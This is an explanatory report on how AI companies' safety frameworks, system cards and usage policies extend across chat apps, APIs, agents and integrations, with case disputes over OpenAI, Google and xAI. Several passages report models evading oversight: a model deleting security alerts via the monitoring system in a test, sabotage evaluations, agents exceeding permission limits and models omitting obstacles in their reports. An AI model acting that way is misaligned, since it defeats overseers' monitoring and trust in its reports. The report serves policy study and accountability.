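# How AI companies' safety commitments carry over to new products, agents, APIs and integrations

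## One model, many products: what has to carry over

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test a model, guard it against misuse and report what they find. They also write rules for their customers and build technical protections. Often they design all of this for one product, such as a chat app, and then offer the same model in other ways. A software firm calls it from its own programs, a bank puts it behind a help button, a cloud company rents it out, and the AI company's own engineers write code with it. Whether the protections cover people in each of these cases depends on what the company attached them to.

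### Models, systems and products

A model, strictly speaking, is a large set of numbers set by training (the weights, or parameters) together with the computation that turns an input into an output. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) adopts roughly this definition after a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. It defines a system as one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. The system includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), the filters that screen inputs and outputs, and any documents the model searches while it answers.

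A product is the thing a person opens or buys, such as ChatGPT. A deployment surface is any route by which someone uses a model. One product can have more than one surface, since people may type to an assistant or talk to it.

Companies use these words loosely. Sun and colleagues observe that commercial providers often sell the weights, filters and system prompt as one bundle and call it a "model". The name "GPT-5" also covers several models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, developers who connect their own software get a "thinking" model and two smaller versions of it, while ChatGPT also has a setting that runs the thinking model with extra computation in parallel. To interpret a test result for "GPT-5", readers need to know which of these OpenAI tested.

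The system around a model can measurably change its behaviour. Anthropic (2026) tested its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 on political requests. The model acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time when tested directly, with no added instructions, and 60.2% of the time on the claude.ai chat site, where the company's system prompt directs it to engage even-handedly.

A Shanghai court made the same distinction in September 2025, when it convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene materials. Sun and colleagues report that the court blamed the developers rather than the maker of the underlying model because components of the app's own system had elicited the content.

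### Who controls each surface

Anthropic lists six ways to reach Claude Opus 4.7, a model it released in April 2026: its chat site, its coding agent Claude Code, its own API, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An API lets other companies' software call a model directly. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a browser or a code runner, to act over many steps. A harness is the software that gives an agent its instructions, tools and limits.

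Control over a model's behaviour depends largely on who writes the standing instructions, who runs the filters and who knows the user. The table shows who usually does each, though contracts can change this.

| Surface | Standing instructions | Filters | User's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's chat app | AI company; the user can add preferences | AI company | AI company |
| API | The customer whose software calls the model | AI company, plus any the customer adds | AI company knows the customer; the customer knows its users |
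| Coding or browser agent | Builder of the harness; the user sets the task | AI company and builder of the harness | Builder of the harness |
| Partner's product | Partner | Partner and AI company, by agreement | Partner |
| Cloud reseller | The cloud company's customer | Cloud company and AI company, by agreement | Cloud company |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, if they want any | Whoever runs the model; often no account exists |
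| Internal use | AI company's staff | AI company | AI company, as employer |

When an AI company offers its model through an API instead of its own chat app, it hands a great deal of control to downstream developers, the companies that build their own products on the model. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, says a model should obey developers and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safe partial answer. Developers can therefore choose the assistant's role, tone and even its point of view. They also deal with the end users, whom the AI company may never identify, which makes an age check or a ban on a particular person hard for the company to enforce.

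*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes four roles: the company that trains a model, the company that serves it, the end user, and the person who retrains it or builds a harness for it. Any of them can defeat a protection. For instance, a company that serves a model to others can lie about which model it is running. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing models in use and found that the technology for fifteen is already in commercial production. This finding applies only where the serving company cooperates and the user has low to medium technical ability.

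With agents, the harness can add ability as well as control. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gives a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day, a software flaw still unknown to the software's makers. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use Big Sleep to argue that a company testing only its model before release can miss abilities that come from what others later build around it. The group, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also say that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully advance the frontier of ability. If that is right, not every new harness needs a new round of dangerous-capability tests, but someone has to judge which ones do.

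An AI company has almost no control over how a model is used once people can download its weights. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which people run on their own infrastructure rather than through ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could train the models to bypass their refusals, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. It also warns that developers and businesses would in some contexts have to add safeguards themselves to match those in OpenAI's own services.

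### Promises, rules and safeguards

Promises about testing and disclosure usually apply to a named model at the time of its release. A company that promises a safety report for each major new model clearly owes one when it launches such a model. If it later puts the same model into a browser agent, it has not released a new model, so whether it owes another report depends on the wording of the promise.

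Usage policies, the rules on what customers and users may do, apply to a company's services. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's usage policies as its expectations for how people use the API and ChatGPT. Someone who chats with a shop's assistant built on the API may have no agreement with OpenAI, in which case the rules bind that person only if the shop repeats them in its own terms. The gpt-oss models fall outside both services, and OpenAI wrote a separate usage policy for them.

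Whether a safeguard carries over to a new product depends on where it is implemented. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI, the maker of the Grok models, as relying on safety training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, system prompts that enforce its basic refusal policy, and filters that check inputs and outputs concerning weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they carry over to any product that uses those weights. A system prompt does not carry over when a customer calls the model with its own instructions, and a filter works only on traffic that passes through it. However, Ansari finds that further training by an outsider removes protections inside the model, while controls on an outside platform can persist.

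Safeguards can also differ between models that one company sells at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the chemical and biological safeguards it had used for the older Claude Opus 5. It reserved a broader set, which also limits some biology research, for the more capable Claude Opus 5.5. A customer who switches models within the same product may therefore get different safeguards.

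### The White House and Seoul commitments

Many current promises come from two sets of voluntary pledges. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed, among other things, to red-team major new models (attack them on purpose to find dangers), protect unreleased weights, mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on each significant release. A clause limited the pledges to especially powerful models. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.

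Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen signatories on what each had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A low score means a company published little evidence, though it may have done work it never disclosed. The drafting of the commitments also partly explains the low scores. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), acknowledged that responsibilities differ with a company's role, yet firms in very different businesses made the same commitments. Some that largely do not develop models promised to secure model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for a specific company or layer of the supply chain.

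The second set of commitments came from an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had signed up. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, meaning rules for testing models for severe risks and for the protections required when tests find them. The full text, reproduced in AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, asks companies to set thresholds of intolerable risk and to consider the context in which they deploy a model. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model or system at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks before Seoul, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI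 Safety Policies* (2024) by the evaluation group METR, so the summit spread an existing practice to companies that had not yet adopted it.

### Coverage gaps

A company can keep a promise about one product while people who use its model through another product go without the protection. OpenAI has promised that in "first-party deployments like ChatGPT" it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on OpenAI's API and instructs it to promote the company's own hotels. A traveller who asks for the best hotel in town gets a slanted answer, but OpenAI has kept its promise because the assistant is not a first-party deployment and OpenAI did not write the instruction. The promise leaves out developers' products because OpenAI wants developers to have control within safety limits, so it treats objectivity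 as a default that explicit instructions can override. Usage policies or consumer law might restrain the travel company, but the promise about ChatGPT does not.

The traveller has encountered a coverage gap, which is a surface, model version or use that a commitment, policy or safeguard does not cover even though the risk it addresses is present there. Many differences between products are not gaps, because the risk is absent. A program that sorts invoices, for example, doesn't need a safeguard against encouraging eating disorders. A gap also doesn't by itself show that a company did anything wrong.

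A company breaks a promise when its commitment covers a release and it does not fulfil that commitment. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and had published no safety report by 9 April. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the model almost certainly fell within Google's White House pledge to report on such releases. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming. The dispute is about whether and when Google kept its promise.

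A safeguard can also carry over to a new product and still fail some of the time. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5 as a coding agent in Claude Code with 61 requests that violated the company's usage policy, such as requests to write malware, and ran each one ten times. The model refused 84.3% of the time. Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards in its products, so the result reflects only the model's trained refusals.

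It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a safeguard is missing or failing. *Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four companies with the same account of an injury after a fight. The models received it as a typed message in the companies' apps, by voice in those apps, and as audio or audio-derived input through the API. Each model answered 30 times in each condition. Every typed and API answer directed the user to medical care. By voice in the apps, Claude and Gemini did so in 25 of 30 answers each, GPT in 21 and Grok in 10. No model asked through the API whether the user was safe, although all four sometimes asked by voice in the apps.

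The study tested one scenario, and its API tests used different model endpoints from its app tests, so the choice of app or API may not explain the whole difference in results. The API models may not have asked about safety because they lacked instructions that the apps carry. In that case, the company would extend the safeguard to the API. Alternatively, the models may have failed to apply something they had learned, in which case the company would retrain them. An outsider who can see neither the instructions nor the training cannot tell which explanation is right.

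## How safety frameworks decide which releases they cover

A company's published safety framework needs a scope clause that determines which releases count as covered deployments. If a new product falls outside the clause, the company can launch it without new tests for dangerous capabilities and still meet its commitments. The company writes the clause and decides what it means when the wording is unclear.

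### OpenAI's coverage test

The current, second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. It covers three kinds of capability, which OpenAI calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, for example, it would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of risk, such as by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

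Section 3.2 contains the general test. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the ways severe harm could come about in a given deployment, the protections against each, and the evidence that they work. To apply the test, OpenAI has to answer three questions:

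1. Is this a new deployment, or a change to an existing one?
2. Could the model or system plausibly reach High or Critical in a Tracked Category?
3. Does an existing Safeguards Report already deal with the risks at that threshold?

The framework covers the release if the answers are yes, yes and no.

If OpenAI gives one of its existing models control of a web browser, that is an updated deployment. If the model already counts as High in biology, OpenAI must check whether its Safeguards Report covers what the browser adds. OpenAI's biological tests already examine whether a system can use tools directly, for instance to order precursor materials online, so the existing report may be enough, and the framework would then require nothing new. However, if the report assumed that the model could only give advice, the framework applies to the update.

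This procedure does not cover most everyday harms. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework would not cover a voice mode that made lonely users dependent on ChatGPT unless it also brought a tracked ability near a threshold. OpenAI says its wider safety work deals with many smaller harms. In version 2, it also removed persuasion from the framework, a risk it now handles through its rules on model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

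OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system that substantially extends the frontier of ability, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use
- any significant change in the conditions under which it deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply
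- minor updates and distilled models (smaller models that learn from a larger one's outputs) whose abilities have risen by an unexpectedly large amount

The example about changed conditions matters most for new products because it can cover an old model whose abilities have not changed. However, OpenAI does not define what counts as a significant feature. A separate example covers agents, and it partly answers the concern of Goemans and colleagues that a harness can add abilities after a company has tested the model. An agent that only matches existing ones doesn't fit that example, even if far more people will use it, so the framework would cover it only if it met the general test. OpenAI can recognise an unexpectedly large rise in ability from a minor update only by measuring it, so something has to prompt a test before anyone knows that the framework required one.

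A footnote covers models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (compresses by storing the weights less precisely). If OpenAI has determined that the original model did not cross a High threshold, these versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The exception is when there is reason to believe that ability has increased significantly. This avoids repeating a full set of tests on every small variant. But the footnote doesn't mention versions of a model that did cross High. By February 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), the company was treating its recent models as High in biology, so the footnote no longer covered their smaller versions. Those might still require no new work if an existing Safeguards Report dealt with their risks. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those it has already built.

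When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, makes the final decision. Its conclusions about safeguards are only recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group may seek outside opinions on the evidence, but outsiders have no vote. Employees can report suspected violations.

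Once the framework covers a model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it and submits a Capabilities Report to the group, which can ask for deeper investigation. The tests are meant to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so testers use its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available harnesses. OpenAI treats any single result as a minimum because better harnesses may appear later. It says it will reassess its tests as needed but gives no schedule.

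### Whether version 2 still applies

OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices on 18 August 2026. By then, one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the change more mildly, promising to "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security safeguards together across training and deployment.

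OpenAI still seems to use version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, although the company has added to it. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, linked to version 2. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has the same three Tracked Categories, and passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) show that OpenAI still rates models as High or Critical.

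The additions matter because version 2 contains little about models at the Critical level. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra did so before the update. OpenAI paused some training and described stronger safeguards in separate announcements, so the framework leaves out part of what now applies to the company's most capable models.

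Some of the new rules apply to activities inside OpenAI, whether or not it later deploys the model. OpenAI now requires its expanded monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools.

### How other commitments draw the line

Where the White House commitments of July 2023 referred to particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. That frontier moves whenever any company releases a stronger model, so a company's most capable model ever could fall outside this scope if a competitor had already released a better one. A new app or agent built on an existing model would also fall outside it.

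OpenAI's thresholds describe levels of ability, so a competitor's release doesn't change whether the framework covers a model. However, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguard requirements, as long as the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI's protections remain stronger than the other developer's.

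According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks violations of company safety policies and wants outsiders to set the standards. On Gallagher's account, Google's trigger is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because an update can qualify by performing much better in general, without anyone first judging that it might be dangerous. The hard part is deciding what counts as an update and how large an increase is material.

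xAI's framework of August 2025 includes a numerical limit. A model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models say things they otherwise treat as false when under pressure to lie, cannot be deployed. A number leaves little room for argument about whether a model exceeds the limit, though a company can still argue about which models the limit applies to.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a given capability, the company would put a given safeguard in place or pause. Because this condition depends on the model's capability, a new product built on the same model does not by itself change what the condition requires. Gallagher reports that in February 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic dropped the core commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could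 not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason: it created great pressure to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, because finding otherwise could force a very costly slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result, but the same incentive exists under scope clauses wherever a company both decides whether its framework applies and bears the consequences.

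### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents. It was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework plainly covered the release, but there was a dispute over whether the High rating also required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions.

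Whether a model at High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment even if it lacks long-range autonomy depends on how one reads the table of tracked capabilities in OpenAI's framework. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. The safeguards column requires protections "meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment, with no further condition. The words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the next column, which describes the risk. There, OpenAI explains that a model with both capabilities could bypass sandboxing (isolation from other systems) or monitoring, and so undermine OpenAI's control over every other risk.

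OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when a model also showed long-range autonomy, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. According to Gallagher, OpenAI also acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

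OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. Under the framework, staff choose safeguards by identifying the plausible ways harm could occur and then finding protections against each. If a model needs long-range autonomy to escape its controls and lacks it, the safeguard has nothing to prevent. A separate table of less developed research areas also supports OpenAI's reading. Its entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category. If that applied to models without long-range autonomy, every model rated High in biology would need such a report, although the biology entry in the main table mentions only security and misuse. The entry makes more sense as a rule for models that have both long-range autonomy and a High or Critical rating.

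But this also weakens OpenAI's case. If the research table already covers models that combine a High rating with long-range autonomy, the misalignment requirement in the cybersecurity entry would add little unless it also applied to other models. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can show a deployment is safe from a misaligned model. On this approach, OpenAI should have argued in a Safeguards Report that the model lacked autonomy, with evidence for the Safety Advisory Group to assess, instead of skipping the safeguard for that reason.

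The critics' reading therefore fits the text better. It was also the natural reading before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary comparing version 2 with its predecessor, said a High cybersecurity rating would probably trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

The evidence about autonomy was mixed. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on carrying out 15 simulated attacks on computer networks that each required planning and linking many steps. It succeeded in 12, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI closed this loophole, the model failed the scenario. The security firm Irregular also tested the model on another set of multi-stage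 attacks, called CyScenarioBench, and it solved none of them.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, also examined a near-final version. When instructed to sabotage machine-learning work, the model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that gains like this may reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI made this kind of argument about autonomy. However, Apollo's tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide sabotage under realistic monitoring.

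The published safeguards for the launch mostly addressed misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse destructive requests, monitored conversations for dangerous activity, tracked accounts and asked some heavy users to verify their identity. These measures offer little protection against a model that acts against OpenAI from within.

A month later, OpenAI returned to the issue in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, writing that its cybersecurity work had focused mainly on misuse, but that at the High level internal deployment itself became "a meaningful surface to consider". It had no evidence yet that GPT-5.4 Thinking had a tendency to escape or sabotage research, or the long-range autonomy to succeed. It based this on proxy tests such as TerminalBench, which sets tasks in a computer's command line, and on its monitoring of similar models at work, which showed that they had limited ability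 to sustain a goal. A Safeguards Report could contain this sort of evidence, though proxies cannot establish whether a model has an ability that nobody can test for directly.

By November OpenAI had changed its approach for its strongest models. In the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the company says it has strengthened its internal safety and security against human misuse and unauthorised, misaligned behaviour by the models.

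### Gemini 3 Deep Think and whether a mode is a model

In Deep Think mode, Google's Gemini models spend longer reasoning before they answer. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations, since Google promises in its safety framework to carry out evaluations after a material increase in performance.

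Google's spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed it could safely launch the model. The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a separate model card. Gallagher takes this to suggest that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that users had had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

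This suspicion is reasonable, but the scores do not prove it. They compare a mode that spends more computation on each question with a model without that mode, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation rather than from new weights. The release of Gemini 3.1 Pro so soon afterwards makes a new model more likely, but does not show which weights Google used on 12 February.

If Google had changed the weights, the tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered a different model and Google's first reply was wrong. Even if the weights were the same, those tests could be out of date, because a model that solves more than twice as many reasoning problems when it thinks for longer may also do better at planning a cyberattack. The old tests would carry over only if Google had run them with a comparable amount of reasoning or left a large enough safety margin. OpenAI's framework addresses this more directly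 by requiring testers to use the most capable settings.

In either case, a rise from 31.1% to 84.6% seems clearly material. If "update" means only a change in the weights, Google can argue that its promise doesn't cover a new mode. The promise would then depend on a technical detail that users cannot check, even though they get the same added ability either way.

Google may still have kept its commitment. The wording Gallagher quotes requires evaluations, and Google says it carried out additional ones. Whether they were sufficient depends on whether they tested for the dangerous capabilities in the framework, which Google's reply doesn't make clear. Outsiders can establish only a narrower failure, which is that Google published no results they could use to check its answer.

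### Grok Code Fast 1 and the purpose of a model

xAI published its full framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had set itself under the Seoul commitments. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9% on MASK. The framework's limit was 50%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

One argument for that view is that MASK measures whether a model will make false statements under pressure, and someone who uses a model only to complete code may rarely ask it for statements of fact. A limit designed for a general assistant might block a useful tool for reasons that have little to do with how people use it.

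However, the rule that Gallagher describes applies to models and has no exception for coding, though xAI could have written one a week earlier. Such an exception would have been hard to justify, because people rely on a coding agent to tell them whether the tests passed, which files it changed and what it failed to do. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Models that do this kind of job can therefore give incomplete reports. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when a model acts through tools.

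A model's intended purpose also doesn't limit what developers do with it once they can call it through an API. An exception for coding models would be safe only if xAI restricted them to coding or added other protections.

xAI kept the limit after the episode. Its later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just below the limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison works only if it is a dishonesty rate. The model therefore complied with the rule even though it lied in almost half of the test cases.

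### A second document for the law

California's law on frontier AI requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice places similar obligations on its signatories. A company that submits its most demanding framework to a regulator may turn every promise in it into a legal obligation. This gives companies a reason to write a second, more modest document for regulators and keep the first one voluntary, so they can change it more freely.

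Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the California law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards tied to them, and sees it as an attempt to minimise what the law could enforce. Anthropic had endorsed the law on the understanding that companies would have to explain how they assess and reduce risks. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher cites, argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. This supports letting companies revise their methods, but it doesn't explain why the enforceable document should contain fewer commitments than the voluntary one.

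OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and that the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The new document is now OpenAI's official framework under the California law and its public summary under the European code. The two frameworks differ in what they cover and how they define harm.

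| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Releases covered | New or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing report addresses | Models that meet the definitions in California and EU law, which use computing-power thresholds |
| Internal use | Significant agents that extend the frontier; safeguards for large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity, and during development at Critical | "In some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight |
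| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident |
| Main risk areas | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
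| Required response | Particular safeguards at each threshold, and a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | Appropriate safeguards, and no deployment while the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level |

The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's legal document, sets a financial threshold for severe harm more than a hundred times lower than the Preparedness Framework does. In biology and cybersecurity, however, its middle tier uses nearly the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, and its top tier matches Critical. The lower financial threshold therefore doesn't require OpenAI to introduce safeguards at a lower level of ability. A model that could help cause 60 deaths would count as a severe risk only under the Frontier Governance Framework, though OpenAI would test it for much the same abilities under either document.

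The legal document covers some risks that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not. Harmful manipulation is one of its four areas, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Framework in 2025. The coverage is thin, however, because OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and considers monitoring after release more suitable than testing a model beforehand. Protection therefore depends mostly on the systems around the model, which can differ between products.

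The legal document's tiers also lack the list of responses found in the Preparedness Framework. For example, the document doesn't require misalignment safeguards when a model reaches the middle cybersecurity tier. If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose today, the disputed wording would be in the voluntary framework, not the one OpenAI designated under California law.

The legal document is more explicit about integrations. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Its examples include further training that materially changes a model's abilities, a serious incident, and new uses or integrations into OpenAI's own systems that materially increase risk. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable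 models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code. Under the first exception, OpenAI could skip an update for a product that makes an unchanged model riskier, unless it treats the integration itself as a reason to update.

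## What system cards cover and what they leave out

OpenAI's framework requires Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, but the company keeps these internal. Outsiders mostly rely on the system card, a published report on the safety testing of a release. Google and xAI call it a model card. Apart from some recent legal duties to report, a company decides whether a new product gets its own card, shares one with other products or gets none.

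### Choosing what a card describes

Most cards describe a single model, but companies also write them for a family of models, a mode, a product or an update. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists one card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and another for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which operates a computer through its screen. A single card covers four Gemini 3.8 audio models. In August 2025, the Deep Think mode had its own card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), but the index lists none for Gemini 3 Deep Think, the release in the February dispute.

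OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for a product, ChatGPT Images 2.6, and one for a safeguard, a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which have different prices. OpenAI rated all three High in biology and cybersecurity but adapted the safeguards to each model.

A system card that covers several models saves a company from describing the same methods repeatedly, but readers may assume that a result for the strongest model also holds for the cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which now includes the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, gives separate results for each model. When tested without OpenAI's other safeguards, Astra and Sol responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology requests, and Luna to 98.5%. Although Luna is the least capable of the three,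 it failed about seven times as often as the other two.

Anthropic sometimes writes one card for a model that it sells in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Fable as the version for general use, with additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also wrote a single card for the previous pair in June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

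Few cards separate their results by deployment surface. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is an exception, with evaluations for both the consumer app and the API. A month later, xAI explained in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that its API adds a fixed set of safety instructions and filters on users' inputs. The API therefore provides some protection whatever instructions a developer writes.

Companies also disagree about whether an early release needs a card. Google's index has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released the model only as an experiment. In June 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of trusted partners early access to GPT-5.6 and published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) the same day. It published the full card thirteen days later. Calling a model "experimental" is a poor reason to delay publishing a card if the public can already use the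 model, since the label doesn't change what the model can do.

### Addenda and references to earlier cards

A full card sets out the methods, results and safeguards for a release in one document. OpenAI's Astra card, published on 3 September 2026, reports on harmful requests, users under 18, images, jailbreaks (attempts to bypass refusals), and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails or web pages). It also covers dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's internal use of the model.

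An addendum describes what is new and relies on an earlier card for the rest. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 and described its safety measures as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A week later, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) for a version of the model optimised for its coding agent, Codex. The addendum distinguishes protections in the model, such as training against harmful tasks, from protections in the product.

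OpenAI added two appendices to the Astra card in September 2026, the first on Sol and Luna and the second on dots. Dots are agents that run continuously on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and follows up with users by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI ran some tests on Astra in both the dots and Codex harnesses, and found similarly low rates of severe misbehaviour.

OpenAI also built tests around the way people would use dots. In one test, an agent completed a first task, a series of related tasks and a final task, while the limits on what it was allowed to do often changed without notice. OpenAI flagged moderate breaches of those limits, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five intermediate tasks and 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the breaches were severe. Testing only single tasks would have missed this increase,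 so OpenAI needed evidence specific to dots.

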